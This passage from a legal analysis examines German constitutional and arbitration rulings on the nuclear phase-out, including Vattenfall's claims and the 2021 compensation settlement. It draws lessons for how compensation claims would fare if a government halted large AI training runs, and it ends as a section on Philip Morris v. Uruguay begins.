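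Parliament then passed a law that took effect on 6 August. It cancelled the extra allowances and, for the first time, fixed a closing date for every plant. Eight reactors immediately lost the right to operate. Their combined capacity was 8,336 megawatts, according to World Nuclear News' *Court backs German utilities' compensation claim*. The other nine had to close in stages by the end of 2022.

E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. The magazine Blätter reported that they wanted €19 billion in damages, and that the fourth large operator, EnBW, could not join them because it was state-owned. Vattenfall belongs to the Swedish state, but the Court made an exception for it because it had no other way to challenge a statute and because EU law protects the freedom of Swedish companies to do business in Germany. A sovereign wealth fund from outside the EU that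 controlled a German data centre could not use the EU argument.

### What the utilities owned

Article 14 of Germany's Basic Law protects property but lets parliament define its "content and limits". The Federal Constitutional Court therefore first asked what the utilities owned. The land and the reactors plainly counted as property, as did the possibility of using them.

The Court held that the operating licences were not property. It described them as state permission to do something dangerous that the law otherwise forbids. Before treating a right granted by the state as property, the Court looks for some power to dispose of the right and a substantial contribution by the holder, and it found neither in a nuclear licence.

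The Court did not consider the electricity allowances property in their own right, because a company could transfer them only to another German nuclear plant and they were worthless without a reactor. But it protected them as part of an owner's use of its reactor, because they determined how much the owner could still use it. Cancelling them therefore interfered with property, and parliament had to justify the interference.

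At least for Germany, this gives a fairly clear answer to the question the Federal Circuit left open in Ligado. If parliament introduced a licence for large training runs, the licence itself would probably not be property, but a developer that lost it could still complain that it could no longer use its cluster as intended.

### Why closing a reactor is not expropriation

The Basic Law requires compensation for every expropriation. The Court held that an expropriation occurs only when the state takes property from its owner and the state or someone else acquires it. The 2011 law transferred nothing to anyone, so it was not an expropriation. A restriction on use is not an expropriation even if it leaves the property worthless. The Court also rejected the utilities' theory of a "quantitative partial expropriation", in which the state takes a measurable part of the owner's use of the property.

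Over the decades, the Court had extended the protection of property to patents, copyrights, shares and even a tenant's right to occupy a home. It reasoned, in part, that parliament needs room to adjust such rights without paying compensation each time. The Court also observed that the state often removes things because they burden the public, without wanting to own them, as when it bans the import of dangerous dogs.

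German law therefore has no equivalent of the *Lucas* rule, under which an American government usually has to pay for a total loss. A German order that only stopped a training run would not be an expropriation. Even an order to delete the weights would probably not be one, since nobody would acquire them. If the government gave the weights to a public laboratory, it would probably have to compensate the developer.

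Owners still have considerable protection. A law that restricts the use of property must be proportionate, respect legitimate expectations and treat similar owners alike. If the burden would otherwise be too heavy, parliament can sometimes save the law by adding measures that offset the burden. The Court prefers exemptions or transitional periods and regards money as the exception. It also considers how far the owner is responsible for the problem. A developer whose own model prompted the halt would be in a weaker position than one halted because of a rival's model.

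In Germany, an owner cannot accept a disproportionate law and claim compensation for it, but has to challenge the law itself. An American developer in the Court of Federal Claims must do nearly the reverse, conceding that the halt was lawful and seeking compensation. A company with operations in both countries would have to plan its lawsuits carefully, because its German lawyers would be disputing what its American lawyers conceded.

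### Reacting to an accident abroad

The utilities received no compensation for their largest loss. When parliament cancelled the 2010 allowances, it removed more than 1,804 terawatt-hours (TWh) of permitted generation, nearly twice what the plants had left from 2002. The Court thought the 2010 allowances deserved little protection because parliament had granted them as a matter of energy and climate policy, and the companies had neither earned them nor received them as compensation. The federal government had suspended them about three months after the law took effect, before the companies could have reorganised their business around them. The cancellation also spared the public an average of 12 years of risk from each reactor.

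The utilities' best argument was that parliament had contradicted itself. In 2010 it had considered the known risk acceptable for another 12 years, and a few months later it decided the opposite, although Fukushima had revealed nothing new about German reactors. The Court did not dispute the last point, and noted that the bill itself referred only to a "reassessment" of the risks. But it held that parliament could react to the events in Japan "even though no new finding as to dangers could be derived from them". Whether to permit a high-risk technology is a political decision that depends partly on public acceptance, so an elected parliament may respond when the public becomes more afraid.

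The Court put limits on this freedom. It declined to say in general how far public fear can support a serious interference with basic rights, but any such interference needs weighty reasons, based on "realistically recognisable" dangers behind the fear. A mere wish to follow changed public values will often not justify a sudden change of policy that destroys investments deserving protection. The nuclear law met this test because the danger was real and already known. The Court also thought that assessing risks with a very low probability and enormous possible damage depends especially heavily on political judgment.

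If a model trained abroad caused great harm and parliament then banned large training runs, although nobody had found a similar fault in any German model, the German government would certainly cite this passage. Developers would object that AI is not nuclear power. In the nuclear case, the Court could draw on decades of legislation and case law that treated reactors as exceptionally dangerous, and engineers broadly agree on how a reactor can fail. Experts disagree much more about whether a training run could lead to a catastrophe. The objection is serious, but the industry's own statements weaken it. When OpenAI paused training in August 2026, it gave a warning about cyber capability that is at least some evidence of a recognisable danger.

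In 2016 the Court also rejected the utilities' arguments that parliament had acted too quickly and on poor information. AI developers would be likely to make both arguments too. The Court replied that a law must be justified in the end, but that the Basic Law imposes no separate duty on parliament to investigate the facts or give reasons for it.

The other argument was that Germany would remain exposed to reactors just across its borders. The Court said that a measure is suitable if it might help to achieve its aim, and that reducing the risk from German reactors was enough. An AI developer could make a stronger version of this argument, because users in Germany could have access to a dangerous foreign model on the day of its release. The government would answer that training in Germany adds other dangers, such as criminals stealing the weights. That answer would probably satisfy such a lenient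 test.

### The allowances from 2002

Parliament had less freedom with the older allowances. The fixed closing dates left Vattenfall with about 46,000 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of allowance that it could not use in its own plants, roughly 30% of its original allowance and about 66% of what it still had at the end of 2010. RWE's shortfall was between about 36,000 and 42,000 GWh, depending on how intensively its remaining plants would run. This was 5% to 6% of its original allowance but around a fifth of what remained. The shortfalls equalled about four and a half years of one plant's output for Vattenfall and about four years for RWE.

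The two companies could not easily sell what they were unable to use, because only E.ON and EnBW had spare capacity and the Court expected them to dictate the price.

The court held that these allowances deserved special protection because they belonged to a transitional arrangement. In 2002 parliament had taken away the utilities' right to run their plants indefinitely, and in return had given them a reliable basis for recovering their investments and earning a reasonable profit. Such an arrangement can be ended early only if the government expects serious harm to important public interests from continuing it, and a changed political view of the risk is not enough.

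The Court also objected to the unequal treatment of the operators. E.ON and EnBW could use all of their 2002 allowances and would have capacity to spare. Vattenfall could not, mainly because parliament closed its Krümmel plant after 27.36 years, while every other plant got roughly the 32 years on which the 2002 law was based. Nobody had identified a specific safety fault at Krümmel that would explain the difference. Operators had reported more incidents on average at reactors of the same type, but the Court did not accept that average as a reason to treat Krümmel worse.

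Krümmel had been out of service for repairs since 2007, according to the Bundestag's research service, but the Court did not accept that Vattenfall had caused its own shortfall, because the 2002 law had set no deadline and the company had no reason to hurry. That reasoning could help an AI developer that had voluntarily paused training before a halt. If the rules at the time allowed it to resume whenever it liked, it should not be faulted for pausing, although the pause may still reduce the loss it can prove.

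It also mattered that parliament could easily have avoided the two shortfalls. Together they equalled about eight and a half years of one plant's output, compared with some 262 years in the original allowances. Parliament could have arranged the closing dates so that both companies could use up their allowances without delaying the end of nuclear power.

The Court left the law in force and gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to correct it. Parliament could extend the life of some plants, make sure the companies could transfer their allowances on reasonable terms, or compensate the companies. Compensation had to be adequate but did not have to match the full value of the lost electricity.

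An AI law could create the same kind of right. Suppose parliament decided to end very large training runs but first gave each developer a fixed allowance of computing power to recover the cost of its cluster. If parliament then cut the transition short because voters had become more worried, developers with unused allowances would have a strong claim, particularly if their rivals had been able to use all of theirs. A developer that had dropped a lawsuit in exchange for its allowance would have an even stronger claim, because the Court gave the Mülheim-Kärlich allowance extra protection for that reason. Governments that expect to tighten their rules later should therefore be careful about what they promise during a transition.

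### Frustrated investments

A frustrated investment is money an owner spends in justified reliance on a law that becomes worthless when parliament reverses the law. The utilities had no right to keep the 2010 allowances, but the Court held that they were due a settlement for some of the money they had spent because of those allowances. E.ON and RWE had given detailed examples, saying that they had invested in the Isar 1 and Unterweser plants because of the extension, and that without it RWE would have closed Biblis A in mid-2011 and made no further upgrades there.

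Parliament had encouraged the companies to invest by extending the plants' lives. The Court said the companies did not have to expect a complete reversal before the next election. The state remained responsible for the trust it had created, even though it had very strong public reasons for closing the reactors.

According to the judgment, the short period of protected reliance began on 28 October 2010, when the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted for the extension. It ended on 16 March 2011, when the federal environment ministry gave notice of the moratorium. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release, dates the vote to 8 December 2010, which is the date of the finished law. The judgment is authoritative, and the difference would matter to a company that had ordered equipment in November.

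The utilities had wanted an earlier starting point. The governing parties had announced the extension in their coalition agreement of October 2009, and the bill went to parliament in September 2010. The Court held that companies that invest based on an announcement or a bill do so at their own risk. But it held that the companies could rely on the new law, even though critics had disputed its constitutionality from the start.

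This rule would have helped Barnwell's owners only if Congress had passed a law guaranteeing them the right to operate. Officials had encouraged them for years, but that would not have been enough in Germany either. A claim based on President Trump's promise in September 2026 not to limit AI development would fail for the same reason. A developer would have a much better claim if parliament passed a law to encourage large training runs, the developer then bought chips for such a run, and parliament repealed the law within the same term.

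A developer that had relied only on the absence of any restriction would find it harder to claim compensation. The Court said that Article 14 does not generally protect companies against changes in the rules for their business or the effects of those changes on their market. But if a law directly stops or severely limits the use of property, parliament has to consider a settlement for investments made in justified reliance on the earlier law. A ban on large training runs might have that effect on a cluster suitable for little else, but most clusters have other uses.

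The judgment pleased both sides to some extent. Blätter read it as a clear victory for the state. *Vattenfall v. Federal Republic of Germany*, a master's thesis by Minnemann (2021), called it a big win for the operators. The state won easily in terms of electricity, because the companies were entitled to a settlement for less than 5% of the generation they lost. They were also entitled to whatever they had spent in those few months. The Court's order on costs also suggests a win for the state, which had to pay only a third of RWE's and Vattenfall's legal expenses and a quarter of E.ON's.

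### The three-month moratorium

The government fared much worse with the orders that ministers had issued in March 2011. On 18 March, Hesse's environment ministry ordered RWE to shut down Biblis A for three months and not to restart Biblis B, which was already offline for an overhaul. The ministry relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which allows a temporary shutdown when radiation could endanger life, health or property.

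The ministry argued that a suspicion of danger was enough to justify the halt, and that a suspicion existed whenever well-founded uncertainty made it impossible to rule out damage completely. It did not say that anyone had found a fault at Biblis. Experts would examine the plants during the three-month halt.

The law professor Joachim Wieland writes in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende* that little of the decision was Hesse's own. The states had insisted that the federal environment ministry supply the reasons for the orders, and Hesse copied most of them from a letter that arrived from Berlin on 16 March. Hesse also skipped the formal hearing that state law required, saying it already knew RWE's views from the company's statements to the media. The Öko-Institut (2011), an environmental research institute, concluded that the orders were probably unlawful, because nobody had fully assessed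 the danger at any of the seven plants.

RWE sued on 1 April 2011. On 27 February 2013, Hesse's higher administrative court in Kassel ruled that the orders had been unlawful. The Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), a state parliamentary inquiry report, explains that the missing hearing and the substance of the order were each sufficient on its own to decide the case.

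According to Wieland, the judges found three substantive faults in the ministry's order. First, there was no concrete danger when the ministry issued it, and the general claim that events in Japan justified a new look at the risks was too vague to establish even a suspicion of danger. Second, the ministry had not exercised its own discretion, because it had simply referred to a decision by the federal government and the state premiers, who had no legal power to make it. Third, the ministry had not weighed whether a shutdown was suitable, necessary and proportionate. The judges added that a new assessment of the safety concept was a matter for parliament and for future licensing decisions, and could not justify closing a plant that already had a valid licence.

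On 20 December 2013, the Federal Administrative Court refused to hear Hesse's appeal. Hesse's government put the state's litigation costs, excluding any damages, at about €1.1 million in court fees and about €958,000 for its own lawyers, according to kleineAnfragen's *Gerichts- und Anwaltskosten aus den Biblis-Urteilen*.

The Kassel ruling and the Constitutional Court's judgment are more consistent than they first appear. Both courts accepted that Fukushima had revealed no new danger at German plants. Parliament could act anyway because it decides which risks the country will accept. A ministry has only the powers parliament gives it, and to act in this case it needed at least a well-founded suspicion of danger at a particular plant.

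Hesse might have had a better case with more specific evidence. Wieland points out that many German plants were not designed to withstand a deliberate crash by a large aircraft. The ministry could have examined Biblis for that weakness and heard RWE's response before ordering a shutdown.

An AI regulator that wanted to halt a training run after an accident at another company would face the same problem. Unless parliament had given it a wider power, it would need test results or other evidence about the specific model being trained. That evidence could be hard to get if the regulator wanted the halt to find out whether the model was dangerous. Parliament could solve the problem in advance with a law that explicitly lets the regulator pause a run for testing, for a fixed period and under stated conditions.

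### What happened to the damages claims

To get any money after winning in Kassel, RWE had to sue the authorities separately in the civil courts, where it sought €235 million. Wieland thought the ministry's mistakes were so obvious that they were at least grossly negligent, and that Hesse was liable. DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* reported that people familiar with the case expected it to settle for less.

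The amount would have been open to dispute. The overhaul of Biblis B was originally scheduled to last until 22 May, so the order could have prevented only about four weeks of operation there. Hesse had also not declared its orders immediately enforceable. A lawsuit normally suspends an order without that declaration, so the government could have argued that RWE chose to keep Biblis A offline after 1 April.

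The other companies had waited to sue. EnBW claimed €261 million in 2014, relying on RWE's success in the administrative courts, but a court in Bonn dismissed the claim in April 2016. World Nuclear News' *German court rejects EnBW's nuclear compensation claim* explains that an April 2011 statement by EnBW had questioned the moratorium's legality but said the company would not go to court. E.ON lost a claim for €382 million in July 2016. The judge said it could have challenged the orders immediately, according to DW's *Court rules against Eon's damage claim* (2016). E.ON had argued that a lawsuit would not have helped, because its plants would still have been offline long enough to cause similar losses.

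These rulings follow from a general principle of German law on official liability that people who carelessly fail to use a legal remedy that could have prevented their loss cannot claim compensation for it. An AI developer that wants to avoid a quarrel with the government in the first weeks of a halt could therefore lose its claim for damages by announcing that it will comply and not sue.

No court decided what the three months of operation lost to the moratorium were worth. On 9 December 2016, three days after the Constitutional Court's judgment, the operators told parliament that they would withdraw their suits over the moratorium, according to *Atomkraftbetreiber kündigen Klagerücknahmen an*, a statement by Vogt and Heil (2016) for the Social Democrats in the Bundestag. The withdrawal was part of a wider deal that limited the companies' liability for nuclear waste. *Nuclear utilities waive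 claims* (Thalman, Wehrmann and Wettengel, 2016) cites a Spiegel report that the operators dropped about 20 lawsuits and gave up claims worth €600 million to €800 million. RWE may have received something of value for its claim in that deal, but nobody can tell how much.

### The compensation law that never took effect

In the summer of 2018, parliament passed a law to carry out the 2016 judgment. Because payments to companies can count as state aid under EU rules, the law would take effect only when the European Commission either approved it or stated in a binding manner that no approval was necessary. On 4 July 2018 the Commission's competition department wrote in a letter that it assumed no formal application was required. The German environment ministry treated the letter as binding and announced that the law was in force.

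Vattenfall went back to the Constitutional Court, which held in *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 29 September 2020* (2020) that the law had never taken effect. Under the Commission's code of practice, letters of this kind are informal and do not bind it, and an EU court had already said so about this letter in 2019. The ministry's announcement could not make up for the unmet condition. The provision for frustrated investments was part of the same law, so it had never taken effect either.

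The Court added that the provisions on the unused allowances would have been inadequate even if they had been in force. Minnemann explains that they required the operators to make serious efforts to sell their unused allowances first, and that the state would pay only for what remained when their right to operate expired at the end of 2022. Yet the Court had found in 2016 that the only likely buyers could largely set the price. A company therefore risked getting too little if it sold cheaply and losing its compensation if it held out for a better price.

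So Vattenfall still had no valid law under which it could claim compensation nine years after parliament closed the first reactors and four years after the Court ordered a remedy. The Court told parliament to act as soon as possible but again did not set a sum. Germany agreed on payments with the utilities in 2021, when it also settled Vattenfall's arbitration claim. An AI developer that won a similar judgment could go out of business before it was paid.

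### Which AI assets would count as property

A developer's chips, buildings and land would count as property, and so would their use. If the developer rented the cluster, its claim to protection would be less certain but still reasonable, because the Federal Constitutional Court listed a tenant's right of possession among the interests it has protected as property. These rules would apply to a halt imposed by a German law. The EU courts would judge a European Commission order under the EU's own charter of rights, which also protects property.

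Article 14 also covers patents and copyrights, which helps a developer with its software. The developer would probably have to present its weights as trade secrets, as in the United States, and the Constitutional Court has mainly protected trade secrets through the freedom to pursue an occupation. In the nuclear case, that freedom gave the utilities no more than the right to property already did. The developer's main complaint would in any case be that it could not finish the model.

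Neither a permit to train nor the revenue that the developer hoped to earn from the finished model would be property, which could remove the largest item in its claim. The developer could still argue that the halt made its cluster less valuable, but a court would ask what else the developer could do with the chips. The utilities had no other profitable use for reactors that could not generate electricity.

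Money spent on an unfinished run would be protected only if the developer was justifiably relying on a law at the time. The best evidence would be invoices from the weeks after parliament voted for a favourable law. Money spent after a ministry announced a halt would probably not be protected, even if parliament had not yet changed the law.

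## Vattenfall's two arbitrations against Germany

Vattenfall also had a route to compensation that its German-owned rivals lacked. As a Swedish company, it could take Germany to arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement that protects foreign energy investments in about fifty countries. It did so twice, first over a coal plant in Hamburg and then over the nuclear phase-out. It settled both claims, so no tribunal decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

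### The coal plant at Moorburg

The fullest account of the first dispute is Vattenfall's *Request for Arbitration* (2009), which gives only the company's side. Vattenfall planned a coal plant with one generating unit at Moorburg, on the Elbe, and the city of Hamburg encouraged it to add a second. The plant needed up to 64.4 cubic metres of river water a second for cooling. In April 2007 Hamburg's environment authority wrote that it could not grant the water permit because warmer water would seriously harm the river's ecology, but it changed its position the following month. That November Vattenfall agreed, among other things, to cool the water further before returning it to the river, and the authority let construction begin.

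The Green Party then campaigned in the 2008 state election on stopping the plant, joined the new government and took charge of the environment authority. On 30 September 2008 the authority granted the final permits, but it tied the use of cooling water to the river's flow, temperature and oxygen level. Vattenfall estimated that these limits would cut the plant's annual output by about 45%. It also objected that the authority had doubled the testing period for a new fish ladder to two years. The ladder was meant to make up for the fish the cooling system would kill.

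In March 2009 Vattenfall claimed about €1.4 billion, arguing that the delays and restrictions breached the treaty's guarantee of fair and equitable treatment and together amounted to indirect expropriation. According to TNI's *Background to the new dispute Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* (2013), this was the first known investor-state case against Germany.

The two sides signed a settlement in August 2010, and the tribunal recorded it in ICSID's *Award* (2011). Hamburg had to issue a modified water permit and release Vattenfall from its 2007 promises to build a discharge cooler and heating pipelines. Vattenfall also expected permits for a cooling tower, which would let the plant run on less river water. Germany admitted no liability, and the agreement did not require it to pay compensation.

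In April 2017 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-142/16 that Germany had also breached the EU's Habitats Directive by approving the plant without properly assessing its effects on protected fish. The authorities had counted on the fish ladder to offset the damage before they had firm evidence that it would work. The Court held that monitoring the ladder afterwards could not make up for the missing evidence. The authorities had also failed to assess the plant's effects together with those of a pumped-storage power station upstream.

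That ruling concerned the September 2008 approval, which Vattenfall considered too strict, and not the settlement. But it means Hamburg was bargaining over a permit whose environmental assessment was already inadequate. The settlement also did not bind third parties. In January 2013 a Hamburg court ruled for the environmental group BUND and barred the plant from using the river for the kind of cooling the permit allowed, although litigation over that decision went on for years.

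A government facing a claim over a training halt could settle in a similar way, by shortening the halt or dropping a safety test. This would cost the treasury nothing, so it might attract less scrutiny than a large payment. But the government would still have to comply with any other law that required the test, and people worried about the model could still sue.

It is hard to say how much the arbitration contributed to the change at Moorburg, because Vattenfall was also suing Hamburg in a German court and the settlement ended both cases. Vattenfall also had a written agreement with the city, which is a better basis for a claim than most AI developers are likely to have.

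### The nuclear claim

Vattenfall owned half of the Krümmel nuclear plant and two-thirds of Brunsbüttel. Both plants lost the right to operate in August 2011. Vattenfall filed a constitutional complaint in February 2012 and a treaty claim for €4.7 billion on 14 May. According to Wolters Kluwer's *A Battle on Two Fronts*, the company said it could not wait years for the Constitutional Court before going to arbitration. The Court ruled while the arbitration was still pending.

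Five companies brought the claim, four of them German. The treaty treats a local company as foreign if an investor from another member state controls it, so Vattenfall's German subsidiaries could sue their own government. RWE and E.ON could not, although the same law had closed their reactors.

UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, an entry in a UN database of investment cases, lists the promises that Vattenfall invoked. Besides indirect expropriation and fair and equitable treatment, they included protection from arbitrary or discriminatory measures and "full protection and security", which mainly concerns physical safety, although some tribunals have extended it to legal security. Vattenfall also invoked an umbrella clause, which obliges a state to keep its other commitments to an investor. That clause might have covered the electricity allowances of 2002, because the utilities had received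 them as part of a negotiated phase-out. The written arguments are not public, so it is unclear how much weight Vattenfall put on each promise.

The tribunal held hearings in 2016 on its jurisdiction, on whether Germany had broken the treaty, and on damages. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Complaint by Vattenfall Against Germany*, Germany's lawyer, Sabine Konrad, complained that Vattenfall still had not supplied accurate figures for its losses, and she described the shutdown as "a comprehensive revision of nuclear energy policy".

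In November 2020 the tribunal held another hearing on damages, shortly after the Constitutional Court published its ruling that the 2018 compensation law had never taken effect. Germany had relied on that law to argue that the treaty claim was no longer necessary. Vattenfall replied that the ruling defeated this argument and that Germany's failure to pay after so many years showed why arbitration was needed.

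According to Wolters Kluwer, Germany accused Vattenfall of inflating its loss in two ways. First, Germany said Vattenfall had valued the lost electricity at the higher prices expected before the shutdown. Second, it said the constitutional case concerned individual plants, while the treaty case concerned Vattenfall's investment in an energy company that had other businesses besides nuclear power. The second argument resembles the denominator problem in American takings law.

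The valuation date could matter even more to an AI developer. On the day of a halt, investors may expect a half-trained model to earn billions. Two years later, a tribunal could look at what comparable models had earned, and the figure might be far lower or higher.

### The objection that EU law barred the case

In March 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Achmea* that the arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia was incompatible with EU law. The clause could require arbitrators to interpret EU law, even though they were outside the EU's court system and could not refer questions to the Court. Germany argued that this reasoning also barred Vattenfall's claim.

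Vattenfall said that Germany had raised the objection too late. The tribunal disagreed because it regarded the *Achmea* judgment as a new fact, according to Linklaters' *Vattenfall tribunal maintains jurisdiction over intra-EU Energy Charter Treaty claim against Germany*. But it rejected the objection itself in its *Decision on the Achmea Issue* (ICSID, 2018). A University of Oxford law blog (2018) explains that the Energy Charter Treaty is a mixed agreement, which the EU joined alongside its member states. The *Achmea* judgment had not mentioned such agreements, and the tribunal declined to extend it to them.

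On 1 March 2021 a Swedish court raised the question again, asking the EU Court of Justice whether *Achmea* applied to the Energy Charter Treaty. Two days later one of the Court's advocates general, who advise its judges, said that it did. On 4 March the tribunal ordered Vattenfall to hand over documents, and the next day the government and the utilities announced their settlement. They had presumably worked out most of the terms before that week, so the timing is weak evidence of what persuaded either side to settle.

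The EU Court of Justice adopted the advocate general's view in *Komstroy* in September 2021. By then Germany had signed the settlement. The tribunal closed Vattenfall's case with ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021) on 9 November, nine and a half years after the company filed its claim.

### Who received what

News reports give different totals for the 2021 settlement. IISD's *European Energy Disputes Update* and Dalton's *Government Agrees Nuclear Phaseout Compensation With Energy Companies* (2021) both give €2.8 billion, but the company figures in Dalton's article add up to about €2.43 billion. That matches the government's bill to amend the nuclear law, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (2021), which puts the cost at €2,428,313,302. The total in Cyprus Mail's *Germany to pay €2.6bn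 to close nuclear plants* (2021) includes a further €181 million that Vattenfall received from E.ON, not from the state.

The bill divided the state's money as follows, in millions of euros:

| Company | Unused electricity allowances | Frustrated investments | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20.0 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
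| All four | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

Vattenfall and RWE received the same price for their unused allowances, €33.22 per megawatt-hour before tax and about €23.25 after tax at 30%. The environment ministry, BMU (2021), told a parliamentary committee that the pre-tax price was the profit a typical nuclear operator could have made. The ministry calculated it by subtracting a real plant's costs from market prices.

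RWE received this price for 25,900 gigawatt-hours (GWh). Vattenfall's payment was more complicated because E.ON could still use some of Vattenfall's allowance in its own reactors. BMU's *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, a summary of the deal, explains that E.ON bought 13,000 GWh at €13.92 per megawatt-hour and the state added €19.30 per megawatt-hour to match the price RWE received. The state paid the full price for roughly 35,000 GWh more. Including E.ON's €181 million, Vattenfall received about €1.61 billion.

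The payments for frustrated investments were less generous. EnBW, E.ON and RWE applied for about €280 million and received roughly half. EnBW got the largest share, although it could not join the constitutional complaint. E.ON gained more than the table shows, because the operator of Krümmel refunded what E.ON had already paid for allowances from that plant.

The state paid Vattenfall about 30% of the €4.7 billion it had claimed in arbitration, or 34% if E.ON's payment is included. The settlement also covered any interest since August 2011, so Vattenfall did somewhat worse than these percentages suggest. According to the introduction to Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, the claim was worth up to €7 billion by the time of the settlement.

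Germany also paid for its own defence, which the ministry said had cost €25.5 million by April 2021, including €10.7 million for lawyers and €8.8 million for forensic accountants. Under the settlement, each side bore its own costs and they split the tribunal's expenses.

In return, the companies gave up all their claims over the phase-out. The contract, Bundesregierung's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), requires a company to repay its compensation with interest if it brings a treaty claim over the deal. It also records that Germany thinks EU law forbids such arbitrations and that the companies disagree. A government that settles with an AI developer should ask for a similar waiver covering the developer's foreign parent and subsidiaries, since any of them might have its own treaty claim.

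### Did the arbitration raise the price?

Boué, an arbitration lawyer in London, thinks Germany paid far too much, and compares the government to someone who pays a ransom after learning that the kidnappers no longer have the hostage. He argues that Vattenfall could not have expected much more than €1.4 billion even if it had won, because investors usually inflate their claims. An award might also have been unenforceable after *Achmea*.

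The comparison leaves out the Constitutional Court, which Boué's article does not mention. Even if the arbitration had collapsed, Germany would still have owed Vattenfall a remedy for its unused allowances. Boué may also have overestimated the protection that EU law gave Germany, because a company can try to enforce an ICSID award outside the EU. Investors with awards against Spain have since tried this in the United States and Australia.

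The other reading is that the constitutional rulings made payment necessary whatever happened in the arbitration. The strongest evidence is that RWE, which had no treaty claim, received exactly as much per megawatt-hour as Vattenfall. If the arbitration had given Vattenfall a special advantage, its rate should have been higher than RWE's.

This evidence isn't conclusive. The government had to treat the two companies alike, so pressure from Vattenfall's arbitration could have raised the payments to both. When parliament prepared the 2018 law, the government expected to pay less than €1 billion for the unused allowances, and three years later it agreed to pay almost €2.3 billion. But the Constitutional Court had meanwhile rejected the rule that the companies must first try to sell their allowances, and that alone would have increased the cost.

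The ministry told parliament that the arbitration had no influence on the amount. It had good reason to say so, because the European Commission had said that Germany did not need to formally notify it of the payments as possible state aid, provided they did not go beyond what the Constitutional Court required. Admitting that Germany had paid extra to end the arbitration could have put the deal at risk.

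In its bill, the government gave another reason for settling. Vattenfall and E.ON owned Krümmel and Brunsbüttel together, but only Vattenfall was entitled to compensation, and it was unclear how a law could constitutionally divide the allowances between them. The government expected the companies to challenge any solution they had not agreed to, so it had reason to pay for a settlement even without the arbitration.

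Politicians on the committee asked whether the government had paid more than the Court required. The energy industry association BDEW pointed out that the bill spared taxpayers from paying the full 2011 value plus ten years of interest. Vattenfall called the deal a "conservative implementation" of the Court's decision, according to IndustryEMEA's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out*. BDEW and Vattenfall both had an interest in making the sum look modest, but the change in valuation date probably saved the state money.

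On balance, the constitutional rulings explain why Germany had to pay and why most of the money went to Vattenfall and RWE. The arbitration may have added pressure to settle quickly and generously, but there is no reliable way to measure how much.

### What the tribunal might have decided

Shortly after the 2016 judgment, Lavranos suggested in *The German Constitutional Court Judgment in the Vattenfall case* (2016) that the tribunal would probably reach a similar result. He expected it to accept that Germany could end nuclear power, but to find the lack of compensation disproportionate because the 2010 extension had encouraged the companies to invest.

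That is a reasonable guess about the general approach, but the details fit Vattenfall poorly. Lavranos describes the closures as an expropriation, which the Constitutional Court had expressly denied. He also relies mainly on investments made after the 2010 extension, but the money Vattenfall received in 2021 was only for the 2002 allowances. A better treaty argument would probably have been that parliament treated Vattenfall worse than its competitors without a good reason. In its comments on the 2021 bill, Vattenfall stressed that the constitutional defect was mainly this unequal treatment.

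Because the tribunal never issued an award, nobody knows whether it would have accepted public fear after Fukushima as a sufficient reason or required evidence of a new danger at German plants. It is also unknown whether the tribunal would have treated the loss of two reactors as an expropriation of the whole investment, and which electricity prices it would have used. Neither AI developers nor governments can therefore cite the case as a ruling on whether a sudden safety ban breaches a treaty.

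The settlement still gives a developer evidence of how a government might value a halted project. Germany started from the profit a typical operator could have made. That profit would be harder to estimate for an unfinished AI model, which has neither the predictable output of a nuclear plant nor a public market price like electricity's.

### Germany leaves the treaty

Germany gave notice in December 2022 that it would leave the Energy Charter Treaty, and its withdrawal took effect on 20 December 2023. Under the treaty's sunset clause, investments made before the withdrawal remain protected for 20 years, until 20 December 2043. The treaty does not protect investments made in Germany after the withdrawal.

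An investor from another EU country would now find it much harder to use the sunset clause against Germany. In June 2024 the EU and nearly all its member states declared that the treaty's arbitration clause had never applied between them. Arbitrators may reject that view, and several tribunals have continued to hear such claims despite *Komstroy*, but courts in the EU are likely to refuse to enforce the awards. The declaration does not affect investors from outside the EU, such as a Japanese company that owned a German power station before the withdrawal.

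The Energy Charter Treaty covers economic activity in the energy sector, so it would not ordinarily protect an AI model or a data centre that only consumes electricity. But if the developer or one of its investors also owned a power plant that supplied the cluster, and a training halt left the plant without its main customer, the owner might bring a claim for the plant, provided it had invested before Germany left the treaty. The owner would still have to show that the government had broken a promise to it, not just to the developer.

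Many other investment treaties have sunset clauses, often lasting 10 to 20 years, so a government that left its treaties on the day it halted AI training could still face claims. To avoid those claims, it would have to leave before foreign investors built the clusters, or also persuade its treaty partners to cancel the sunset clauses.

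## Philip Morris v. Uruguay

Vattenfall and Germany settled before any tribunal could decide whether a sudden safety rule breaches an investment treaty. The tobacco company Philip Morris got a ruling on a similar question in 2016, when it lost a claim over two Uruguayan rules on cigarette packs. Uruguay relied on the World Health Organization's convention on tobacco control, which supported one of the rules much more clearly than the other. All three arbitrators found the better-supported rule fair, and two of them found the other fair as well.

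### The two rules and the claim

Philip Morris International, an American company, bought the Uruguayan cigarette maker Abal Hermanos in 1979 and later placed it under a Swiss subsidiary. That allowed the group to sue under a 1988 treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. As its lawyers pointed out, the treaty has no general exception for public health rules, unlike the treaty between Uruguay and the United States.

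Tobacco was killing more than 5,000 Uruguayans a year in 2009, according to the award that ICSID sent to both sides on 8 July 2016. From 2005 Uruguay banned smoking in enclosed public places, restricted advertising, prohibited words such as "light" and "mild" on packs, and required health warnings on half of the front and back of each pack. Philip Morris did not challenge any of these measures.

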